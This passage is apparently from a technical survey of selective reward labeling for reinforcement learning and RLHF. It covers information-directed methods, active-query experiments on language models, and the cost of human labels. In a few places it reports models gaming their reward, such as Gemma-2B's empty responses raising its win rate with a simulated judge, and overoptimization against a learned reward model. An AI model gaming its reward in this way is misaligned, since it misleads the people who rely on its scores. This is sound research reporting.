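IDRL and information-directed sampling have similar names, and both measure information about a quantity that matters for the decision, but they choose different things. Information-directed sampling chooses which policy to run and incurs regret to gain information. IDRL chooses which reward query to send to the teacher. It ignores regret during learning, so it has no information ratio to minimize.

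The bound on the information ratio therefore doesn't apply to IDRL. It also doesn't limit the number of queries, because the ratio doesn't account for the teacher's time. If an agent could ask about any food without walking to it, its regret in a round would be the same whichever food it asked about. Minimizing the ratio would then mean asking the most informative question every round, even if the answer were barely worth the teacher's effort.

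### The ratio in reinforcement learning

Hao and Lattimore (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, extend the argument to environments with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. They assume that the agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions. If the learning target is the whole environment, they show that the ratio is at most 2SAH³ and the total information over L episodes at most 2S²AH·ln(SLH). The regret is then at most

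√(8S³A²H⁴L · ln(SLH)).

An agent doesn't need to know every transition probability to act well. Hao and Lattimore therefore sort the possible environments into groups, so that the best policy for one environment in a group has almost the same return in the others. The learning target becomes a simplified environment that depends only on the group. There is less to learn about it, by a factor of about S, and the bound falls to

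√(2S²A²H⁴L · ln(4HL)).

With 100 states, four actions and ten steps, the first bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 430 billion episodes, and the second after about 770 million. Choosing a less detailed target therefore greatly improves the guarantee, but the second bound still exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of √(SAH).

Finding the policy with the lowest ratio may take time exponential in S and H. Hao and Lattimore replace the ratio with the expected return plus a constant times the information gain. The information gain splits into a bonus for each state-action pair, which is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the plausible transition probabilities and their mean. The agent can add this bonus to the reward and plan backward as usual. With the right constant, the regret bound for learning the whole environment grows at the same rate as before.

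The shortcut isn't available for the grouped version because nobody knows how to construct the groups efficiently. But Thompson sampling has the same bound without constructing them, so these theorems give no reason to prefer information-directed sampling. Hao and Lattimore point to other problems where information-directed sampling has better bounds, such as bandits in which only a few features matter.

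### Comparisons in place of rewards

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt the method to an agent that knows neither the transitions nor the reward. In each episode, the agent runs a fixed baseline policy and a policy that maximizes expected return plus an information bonus, and the teacher compares the two trajectories. With finitely many states, the regret over T episodes is of order √(SAH⁴T) up to logarithms. This is a factor of √(SA) lower than Hao and Lattimore's bound, although the agent receives less information. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a sharper analysis.

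However, their bonus measures the information in the trajectories and the reward at every step, which the agent never sees, rather than the information in the teacher's answer. The version that Qi and colleagues recommend for practical use leaves the comparison out of the bonus, on the grounds that it would add nothing if the rewards were known. The agent therefore visits state-action pairs whose rewards are uncertain even when comparing whole trajectories would do little to resolve the uncertainty.

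The proof handles this difference by assuming posterior consistency, meaning that the agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the true environment. The bound holds only for sufficiently large T and includes a constant T₀ of unspecified size. The bound doesn't contain κ, but a teacher with a flat preference curve still provides little information per answer, so the agent's beliefs take longer to become accurate, and the theorem doesn't limit how long.

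The fixed baseline can cause the same problem as in Li and Yan's second example. If the baseline earns 0 and two promising policies earn 9 and 10, a Bradley-Terry teacher has to make tens of thousands of comparisons with the baseline before the agent can tell which policy is better. If the teacher compared the two policies directly, a few dozen answers would be enough.

The agent also requests a comparison in every episode, so the teacher must answer queries even while the agent is learning the transitions. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and an average loss of 0.1 per episode, the bound requires about 400 million comparisons, ignoring constants. Kong and Yang's bound for good/bad labels in an environment of that size is 11,000 queries when dim(F) = 10 and Δ = 0.3, because their agent learns the transitions without querying the teacher.

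## Experiments with selective labeling on language models and fixed datasets

Language models are far too large for the bounds above to give useful numbers, so the evidence on selective labeling for them comes from experiments. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a complete response is the action. In a reward query, the teacher picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Writing responses takes only computing time, so the model can write many and the algorithm can choose which two the teacher compares. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), even when another model stands in for the human, as in most of the experiments below.

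### Sixteen responses and a hundred reward estimates

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that their method needs less than a tenth of the labels that offline training needs. They say earlier work reduced the number of labels by a factor of two to five. The team, at Google DeepMind, started from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model trained on text and example responses but not yet on comparisons. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation, all from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The trained model and the original model both answer each evaluation prompt, and the win rate is the average probability that the simulated teacher prefers the trained model's answer. A model that hasn't improved scores about 50%.

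The method spends one label on each prompt:

1. The current model writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, 100 separate reward estimates each predict the probability that the teacher will prefer the first response.
3. The teacher compares the pair for which these 100 predictions have the highest variance.
4. After every 64 prompts, the algorithm updates the reward estimates and then the language model, which writes the next responses.

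The 100 estimates share one large network that turns a prompt and a response into features. Small networks called heads turn the features into rewards. Each estimate is the sum of the outputs of a head shared by all the estimates and two heads of its own. One of these two keeps its random starting weights, and the other learns from the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the learned head can cancel out the random one, so the estimates agree. Elsewhere, the estimates differ because the random heads do. The whole ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

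Like information gain, this variance is zero when all the estimates give a 50% chance that one answer in a pair is preferred, so the rule avoids the uninformative comparisons that volume removal can select. One prompt in the paper asks whether a comment about water in vegetables is positive or negative. Before training, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection can easily waste a label on two wordings of the same answer.

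With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method reached the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

### What the tenfold figure combines

In the offline baseline, the original Gemma model writes every response that the teacher labels. A reward model then learns from all the labels, and the language model trains on that reward model's scores. The new method differs in at least two ways: it keeps updating the model that writes the responses, and it chooses which pair to label.

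To tell these apart, Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods. Periodic RLHF trains a new policy after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Online RLHF updates after every batch of 64, like the full method, but sends the teacher a random pair from the sixteen. Comparing online RLHF with the full method therefore nearly isolates the effect of query selection. The two also have different reward heads, but a larger head didn't help the other methods.

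In the win-rate curves, both in-between methods are well above offline training, and Asghari and colleagues attribute large gains to both online learning and query selection. But they compare label counts only between the full method and the offline one. Savings from separate improvements multiply, so if online updating alone cut the number of labels by a factor of four, selection would account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Someone who already retrains the model as labels come in should therefore expect less than a tenfold saving from choosing which pairs to label.

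The online methods also make more use of unlabeled responses. At each update, they train the language model on pairs that the reward model ranks by itself, such as the best and worst of the sixteen responses, and they do the same for another 64 prompts without querying the teacher. In robotics terms, they replace some reward queries with environment steps.

Online training also needed a fix unrelated to queries, without which performance eventually collapsed. Each update raises or lowers the probability of a response by an amount proportional to p − 1/2, where p is the predicted chance that the teacher prefers it to the other response. Every pair appears in both orders, so a pair with p = 0.7 produces signals of +0.2 and −0.2. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With a constant of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. Stopping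 early or lowering the learning rate also avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

### Uncertainty about choices

Asghari and colleagues call their rule information-directed, but it neither weighs information against regret, as information-directed sampling does, nor compares candidate policies, as IDRL does. Suppose all 100 estimates agree on which of the sixteen responses is best but disagree about which of two bad ones is worse. The rule would send the teacher the two bad ones, although the model only has to learn to write the best one. This waste is limited because all sixteen responses come from the current model and so resemble what it would write.

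The rule also uses a label on every prompt, even if all 120 of its pairs have low variance. Wu and Sun's threshold would leave such a prompt unlabeled. Asghari and colleagues suggest selecting prompts as a next step.

### The simulated teacher

All the labels came from a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both responses, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and picks one at random according to that probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the Gemma model, so its judgments are too complex for the Gemma-based reward model to copy exactly. Asghari and colleagues argue that this makes the results more likely to carry over to people.

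In other respects, the simulator is easier to learn from than a person. Its errors follow exactly the formula that the learner assumes, and it applies one fixed set of preferences to all 200,000 prompts. It also scores the final evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit its quirks would get a higher win rate without writing better answers. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened, because the prompts are internal and the paper deliberately leaves out details needed to reproduce the results.

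### The projection to a million labels

The paper also projects a thousandfold saving: a million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline training. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fit the win rate after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. Writing a₁ and b₁ for the new method and a₂ and b₂ for offline training, the two have equal win rates when (n₁/a₁)^b₁ = (n₂/a₂)^b₂. The saving n₂/n₁ therefore grows in proportion to n₁ raised to the power b₁/b₂ − 1. For it to go from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b₁/b₂ has to be about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. A modest error in the fitted exponents changes the projection by a factor of ten or more.

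A billion labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 that offline training received in the experiment. The curve assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels. If the new method leveled off below that, the saving would shrink. If offline training leveled off below that, it might never catch up, however many labels it received. The experiment supports the tenfold saving for this simulator, but nobody has tested the thousandfold one.

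### Replacing labels with the model's own guesses

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu test a simpler rule that needs no ensemble. The rule builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives a response a high implied reward if the current model is more likely to generate it than the reference model was. Training adjusts the current model so that these implied rewards fit the teacher's answers.

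Their method, ADPO, looks at the difference in implied reward between two responses. If the difference is at least 1.5, the model predicts the teacher's answer with at least 82% confidence. ADPO then trains on the predicted answer, called a pseudo-label, and asks the teacher only about the other pairs. (One formula in the paper has the inequality reversed, but the number of queries rises with the threshold, as it should under the rule described here.)

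The experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model and a fixed dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses and a recorded preference that the paper describes as human. ADPO received a recorded preference only when it queried for one. The scores below are averages over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
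| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO on all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO beat DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped at 35,700 labels, about half the dataset, so a selection rule could recover little. When Ji, He and Gu removed the pseudo-labels, which are the model's own confident guesses, and trained only on the pairs that the rule selected, the scores fell slightly below those of the shorter DPO run. The improvement therefore came from training on the pseudo-labels rather than from the choice of queries alone.

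ADPO's advantage over DPO came mostly from one test. ADPO scored 45.52 on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, compared with 41.88 for DPO. On the other five tests, ADPO averaged 61.7 and DPO 62.0. The paper reports no error bars.

Relying on guesses too early can make a model worse. With a threshold of 1.0, which trusts any guess with at least 73% confidence, ADPO needed only 16,000 labels, but the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell to 20.39, below the 27.9 it scored before any preference training.

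### Better accuracy from the same number of labels

Other studies fix the number of labels and measure whether selection improves the result. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses the same last-layer Laplace approximation as the neural-network version of IDRL. In each comparison, one response has the highest reward under a random draw from the approximate distribution, and a setting α determines the other. At α = 0, the other is the response that makes the outcome of the comparison most uncertain, while at α = 1 it tends to be another strong candidate.

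The experiment used Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, and the reward model PairRM as the simulated teacher. With 1,400 labels, averaged over three runs, the learned reward model predicted PairRM's choices correctly 59.7% of the time at the best α, compared with 56.1% when the pairs were chosen at random and 50% expected from guessing. With 3,500 labels and one run, accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs.

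All five values of α that Cercola and colleagues tried did better than random pairs in both experiments, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best value afterwards. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the random baseline did worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, and part of the larger gap may reflect one unlucky run. Cercola and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not how much the language model's responses improved.

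*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a gain on a much larger scale. A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The experiment trained one model on 256,000 selected examples and another on 256,000 random ones, all from a pool of over a million and labeled by the same annotator. The model trained on the selected examples was consistently better at the benchmark task. It also had a higher training loss, which suggests that the selected examples were harder.

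Zhang and colleagues use their uncertainty bonus to change what the language model writes, rather than to choose pairs. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a simulated teacher, the win rate after three rounds was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for online DPO. They also tried programming problems, where the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases. The trained model solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems on its first attempt, compared with 14.5% for online DPO. They don't report how many labels the bonus would save.

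### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared active selection with random labeling and found no consistent advantage for selection. The experiments used online DPO with four language models of up to seven billion parameters. The tasks were avoiding harmful answers, being helpful and following instructions, with 10,000 comparisons in each setting and three runs per method.

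The selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's responses are least predictable, and then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward. The simulated teachers ranged from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) through stronger ones (Skywork and Beaver, which was trained for safety) to GPT-5. The same teacher also measured the win rate against the model before preference training.

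Random pairs had a higher average win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and teacher, and a lower one in the other 10.

| Task | Model | Simulated teacher | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B | Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | Qwen3-1.7B | Skywork | 62.3% | 64.3% |
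| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% |

With GPT-5 as the teacher, 10,000 selected comparisons made the model slightly worse, while random ones improved it. Selection was also slower, averaging 181 seconds per cycle of choosing queries and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs.

Oh and colleagues suggest that nearly any pair of a modern language model's own responses is a useful example, because the model already has most of the abilities it needs and requires only slight adjustment. By contrast, many clips in the Corridor tasks, where IDRL did much better than uniform sampling, were irrelevant to the choice of policy.

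The selection rule may also explain the null result. A large difference in implied reward means the model already predicts the answer with confidence. ADPO skips exactly those pairs, and Asghari and colleagues choose pairs on which their reward estimates disagree. The null result is therefore strong evidence against this rule but weaker evidence against selection in general. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection strategy and no very large models.

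Selection did help in some fragile settings. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with Beaver as the teacher, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs but stayed the same with selected ones. Results varied widely between runs, some of which collapsed. Selection didn't reliably prevent losses, though. On instruction following with DeBERTa as the teacher, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

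A simulated teacher can reward a failure that a person would notice. In one of these collapses, Gemma-2B's responses to 16 sample prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero over 500 training steps, yet its win rate, as judged by Beaver, rose above 70%.

### When a good rule selects the wrong pairs

Rules with good regret bounds can also do worse than random labeling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tests two rules, DTS and MaxMinLCB, from the theory of dueling bandits, which are bandit problems with comparisons instead of ratings. Both rules found high-quality responses, as the theory predicts, but they produced worse training data than random pairs did. An agent with low regret avoids showing the teacher a bad response, so it tends to compare two good ones. The training data then contain too little contrast between good and bad responses.

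Two other rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, aim to select pairs with a clear difference in quality, and they did better than random selection. The rule of Oh and colleagues also favors large differences, and its apparently conflicting result may be due to how the studies estimate quality. Oh and colleagues take their estimate from the model in training, which may be confident and wrong.

How well a selection rule works also depends on what the labels are used for. Another rule, DeltaQwen, produced the best data for DPO but did worse than random selection when the data was used to train a reward model.

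*ActiveDPO* (2025) trained two language models on each of three sets of selected comparisons. The set that gave one model its highest win rate gave the other its lowest, so labels selected for one model may suit its successor badly. The paper also predicts that selection rules will perform alike when labels are very noisy. If every label is nearly random, no pair can be much more informative than another.

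### Which rewards to reveal in a fixed dataset

*Which Rewards Matter?* studies a setting without noise or changing models, both of which make it hard to see which labels are worth having. The learner has a fixed dataset of transitions (state, action, next state) without rewards. It chooses B states and receives the true rewards at those states. It then treats every other reward as zero and computes a policy by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action. The aim is to choose the B states that lead to the policy with the highest return.

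The learner doesn't fit a reward model, so it can't use a label at one state to infer the reward at another. It can reduce the number of labels only by leaving states unlabeled when their rewards don't affect the policy.

The paper compares several heuristics that need no feedback beyond the labels themselves:

- Uniform sampling picks states at random.
- Visitation sampling favors states that appear often in the dataset.
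- On-policy visitation sampling picks one state at a time and favors those that the latest learned policy visits.
- Guided sampling starts like visitation sampling and gradually shifts toward states that lead to the most valuable state found so far.

The table gives the average return in four small environments when the learner can label 30% of the states.

| Environment | Uniform | Visitation | On-policy visitation | Guided | Best possible choice of states |
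|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 4.6 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 10.3 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| CliffWalk | −1,275 | −463 | −93 | −370 | −84 |
| TwoRooms | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

In Tree, guided sampling with labels for 30% of the states did about as well as uniform sampling with 50%, which had a return of 13.2. In CliffWalk, where a wrong step brings a large penalty, following the latest policy brought the return close to the best possible. In TwoRooms, however, uniform sampling did much better. It needed labels for 50% of the states to reach a return of 0.7, while guided sampling needed 90%. The two rooms meet at a bottleneck that rarely appears in the dataset, so rules that favor frequent states tend to miss it.

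Even the better heuristics often fall far short of the best choice of states. To find out what a better rule might achieve, *Which Rewards Matter?* adds a training phase in which the selection strategy can test sets of states and use the returns of the resulting policies. Checking every set quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states out of 50. A greedy strategy, which repeatedly adds the state that improves the return most, needs only 950 trials for the same problem and came close to the best possible result in the small environments. An evolutionary search with 50 to 200 trials did roughly as well as guided sampling, which needs no trials.

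These trials are also a form of feedback. If a person had to assess every trial policy, making 950 assessments to place 25 labels would not be worth the effort. The training phase could still be worthwhile if the selected states can be reused, and they did remain useful on datasets that other policies had collected in the same environment. Here, the training phase is mainly useful for showing which labels an ideal rule would select.

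The best sets contain states along the optimal path, starting with the goal in Graph. In environments where actions sometimes go wrong, as in Tree, they also include states just off that path, so the agent can return to it after a deviation. States with penalties, such as traps, appear early even when few labels are available.

The last feature depends partly on how the learner fills in missing rewards. If it treats an unlabeled trap as worth zero, only a label can distinguish the trap from an ordinary square. A learner that gave unlabeled squares the lowest possible reward would avoid the trap without a label, but it might also avoid harmless squares on the best route. The value of labels on and near the optimal path is consistent with the idea behind IDRL, since these rewards distinguish between good policies. But a learner that starts without labels can't locate that path at first, which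 explains why no heuristic was best in every environment.

### The savings side by side

The percentages below compare how many labels the methods used to reach roughly equal performance. Where both methods had the same number of labels, the last column gives the difference in results instead.

| Study | Teacher | Labels used | Baseline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Under 20,000 | Offline RLHF with 200,000 | Over 90%, including the effect of online updating |
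| Ji, He and Gu | Recorded preferences, described as human | 32,000 | DPO with 62,000, or 35,700 if stopped early | 48%, or 10% against early stopping |
| Cercola and colleagues | Simulated, PairRM | 1,400 | Random pairs, same number | Not measured; accuracy 59.7% against 56.1% |
| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* | Same annotator for both sets | 256,000 | Random examples, same number | Not measured; better benchmark results |
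| Oh and colleagues | Simulated, several reward models and GPT-5 | 10,000 per setting | Random pairs, same number | None; random ahead in 17 of 27 settings |
| *Which Rewards Matter?* | Simulated, without errors | 10% to 90% of states | Uniform sampling | About 40% in Tree at low budgets; none in TwoRooms |

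## From a query bound to a budget of human labels

The bounds can't directly tell a planner how many hours or dollars a project will need. The bound in Kong and Yang's theorem is H · dim(F)²/Δ² times an unspecified constant, and nobody knows dim(F) for a real reviewer's judgment. But the constant cancels when a planner compares two versions of the same project. If a small pilot shows how many labels one version needs, the formula gives an estimate for the other.

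The table shows how such changes affect two bounds, ignoring logarithms. The last column uses the bound for linear teacher models that follows from Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem.

| Change | Kong and Yang's bound | Bound for linear teacher models |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's accuracy falls from 80% to 65% (Δ from 0.3 to 0.15) | × 4 | × 4 |
| The judgment depends on twice as many features | × 4 | × 2 |
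| Episodes become twice as long | × 2 | × 2 |
| ε halves | × 1 | × 1 |

The first row is the most reliable, because the minimum number of answers for a single label also grows roughly as 1/Δ². The second row is less certain. If asking reviewers to judge politeness as well as correctness doubles the number of relevant features, a company may need two to four times as many labels. The last row holds only if every item is clearly good or clearly bad. Otherwise, halving ε can multiply the number of labels by four or more.

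### What one query costs

In the theory, a comparison of two short answers and a review of a long agent run each count as one query, but the review costs thousands of times as much.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 5,000 hate-speech labels for TikTok comments cost $416, or 8.3 cents each. Workers received £9 an hour, about $12, and the platform charged a fee of one third of their wages. At those rates, 8.3 cents covers about 19 seconds of work per comment. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), an example labeled by three crowdworkers cost £0.41.

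Comparing two chatbot responses costs more. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, though some were authors who worked unpaid. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per comparison by dividing the cost of a 2022 project by the number of samples it collected.

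Reviewing an agent's work takes much longer. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run, with a language model's assessment in front of them. *Counsel* (2026) reports about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison. The vendor that supplied the long computer-use recordings for *AgentHorizon* (2026) reported 3.15 hours of review per recording, over three stages.

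Pay varies too. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average for people who train AI systems at $31 an hour in early 2026. Mercor's website claims an average of $86 an hour for the experts it hires, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026). Both rates are rough guides because they come from a company that recruits such workers.

| Query | Time | Cost at $31 an hour | Cost at $86 an hour |
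|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two chatbot responses | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.09 to $2.58 | $0.24 to $7.17 |
| Assisted check of an agent run | 8 to 12 minutes | $4 to $6 | $11 to $17 |
| Full review of an agent run | 20 to 30 minutes | $10 to $16 | $29 to $43 |
| Comparison of professional work | Over 1 hour | Over $31 | Over $86 |
| All reviews of a long computer-use recording | 3.15 hours | $98 | $271 |

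Ten thousand labels for short comments would cost about $830, while ten thousand reviews of the last kind would cost $2.7 million at the expert rate and take one person about 16 years of full-time work. Some queries require an experiment rather than a person's judgment. *Which Rewards Matter?* gives the example of drug discovery, where checking one candidate molecule takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars.

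One expert answer can sometimes label many runs. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a dataset in which an expert defines the correct course of action once for each prompt, and software then labels every run on that prompt. The dataset has 637 prompts and 5,169 runs, so each expert answer produced about eight labels.

Time can limit labeling as much as the budget does. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who together labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 50,000 pairs would take four to six months. An agent that has to keep working while it waits for labels faces the hard query limits that Efroni and colleagues study.

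### One expert or several cheaper raters

Since the number of labels grows as 1/Δ², a planner can compare raters by dividing the price of a label by Δ². Replacing an expert who is right 80% of the time with raters who are right 65% of the time takes four times as many labels, so it saves money only if each label costs less than a quarter as much.

The next table applies this rule to a 20-minute review by an 80% accurate expert at $86 an hour, which costs about $28.67.

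| Cheaper rater's accuracy | Δ | Labels needed to replace one expert label | Highest worthwhile price per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.4 | $19.91 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 2.25 | $12.74 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 4 | $7.17 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 9 | $3.19 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 36 | $0.80 |

A generalist who takes the same 20 minutes at $31 an hour costs $10.33 per review, and is the better buy if they are right at least 68% of the time. The rule slightly favors the cheaper rater, because when each label must be almost certain, the more exact formula for the minimum number of answers gives a ratio of 4.7 for the 65% rater instead of 4.

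All of this assumes that raters' errors are independent. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.1, the average of n answers is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent answers, a number that never exceeds ten. By Hoeffding's inequality, 154 independent answers from raters who are right 65% of the time are enough to bring the chance of a wrong label down to 0.1%. With the correlation, 154 answers are only as precise as about nine independent ones, and adding more raters hardly helps.

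Language models are an extreme case of cheap raters with shared errors. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models on either human or machine-made comparisons, spending the same amount on each kind. A machine-made comparison on general helpfulness cost about one cent, compared with $1.30 for a human one. At those prices, a machine that was right only 53% of the time would be better value under the 1/Δ² rule than a human who was right 80% of the time.

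At every matched budget up to $1,000, the machine-made data did at least as well on helpfulness as any human dataset. But its advantage stopped growing after a few hundred dollars, whereas independent errors would have kept averaging out as the data grew. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models overtook the best machine-trained versions on helpfulness, though none did on summarization. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the machine-made data limits performance, since one model wrote all the responses and another judged them. The evidence about labels alone is indirect, because the human and machine-made datasets also contained different responses. Another limitation is that an AI judge measured the results.

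Experts also share errors and disagree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average, and they agreed more on law than on the arts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement among experts who rated mental-health AI to their different frameworks and norms. If so, ten reviewers from one school of thought mostly repeat that school's view, and averaging across schools may give a rating that matches nobody's judgment.

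The form of the question also affects how often labelers agree. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students looked for the cause of failures in long agent runs. Two students blamed the same role 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. A planner should expect a smaller margin for labels on individual steps than for broader judgments about the same run.

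### Measuring accuracy in a pilot

The direct way to measure Δ is to give reviewers items whose correct labels are known. If they get 160 out of 200 right, their estimated accuracy is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74.5% to 85.5%. The margin then lies between 0.245 and 0.355, so the number of labels needed is uncertain by a factor of about two. If they get only 130 right, it is uncertain by a factor of more than six, because a similar error in accuracy is a larger fraction of the smaller margin.

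If nobody knows the correct labels, agreement between reviewers gives a rough estimate of their margin Δ. Two independent reviewers with the same margin agree with probability ½ + 2Δ². Experts agreed on 71% of GDPval's comparisons. If every comparison had a correct winner, that implies a margin of 0.32, or about 82% accuracy. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two raters with different margins agree with probability ½ + 2Δ₁Δ₂, so the grader's margin is about 0.25. By the 1/Δ² rule, 1.7 independent grades of that quality would replace one expert grade.

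The agreement rate also doesn't show how difficulty varies between pairs. The 71.4% agreement on research reports could mean that every expert has an 83% chance of being right on every pair, or that experts always agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Kong and Yang's bound depends on the hardest pair, so it gives a finite number of queries in the first case but no finite number in the second. Three answers per pair can't distinguish these cases, but five can, because all five experts would agree on 39% of pairs in the first case and 46% in the second.

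Better tools can increase the margin. On objective questions, *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that people working without language models matched the verified labels 81% of the time, while a language model guided by similar human-labeled examples matched them 93% of the time. If these figures measured accuracy and the errors were independent, the second method would need about half as many labels.

### Extrapolating a learning curve

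The second part of a pilot is to train on a few numbers of labels and see how the policy improves. The early results can be misleading. When Banerjee and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B on human comparisons of summaries, the model's win rate against reference summaries fell at first.

| Human comparisons | Cost at $1.30 each | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
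| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Anyone who stopped after spending $300 would have concluded that labels make the model worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that when a model already has an ability, a small dataset damages it, and improving it takes more data. The other two models, which could barely summarize at the start, showed no such drop.

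*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a recipe for budgeting reward-model labels from a published learning curve. The planner chooses a target score, reads the required number of pairs from the curve, and divides the work between human labels and cheaper machine labels. In the paper's example, the planner has $50,000 and wants to match an earlier reward model, which takes about 290,000 curated pairs. Buying 100,000 human labels at $0.50 each would use up the whole budget. The alternative is 50,000 human labels and 500,000 machine labels at $0.05 each, plus several million automatically filtered pairs at $0.01 each. The human and machine labels alone cost $50,000, so the filtered pairs would put this plan tens of thousands of dollars over budget. The recipe also assumes that a new project will follow the same curve.

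### Labels for checking the finished policy

Query bounds cover the labels for learning a policy but not the labels for checking it. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, the chance that it passes 299 independent episodes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 299 passes therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 passes. If the planner decides in advance to allow one failure, the 1% claim takes 473 episodes instead of 299.

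The episodes must be a random sample of the situations the policy will face. Episodes chosen by an active learning rule don't qualify, because the rule is designed to pick unusual cases. The policy also has to stay fixed, so retraining it after a failure means starting the check again.

If reviewers miss one failure in five, the 1% claim needs 373 passes. If they wrongly report a failure in one good episode in five, a perfect policy will get about 60 reported failures in 299 episodes, and a more reliable reviewer has to recheck each one. At one hour per episode and $86 an hour, 299 checks cost about $25,700.

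### Optimizing against a reward model with few labels

A policy trained on a learned reward model tends to exploit the model's errors. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, but the model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will score about 3.2 standard deviations above average, even though it is no better than the others. Stronger optimization searches more responses and finds larger errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of true performance overoptimization.

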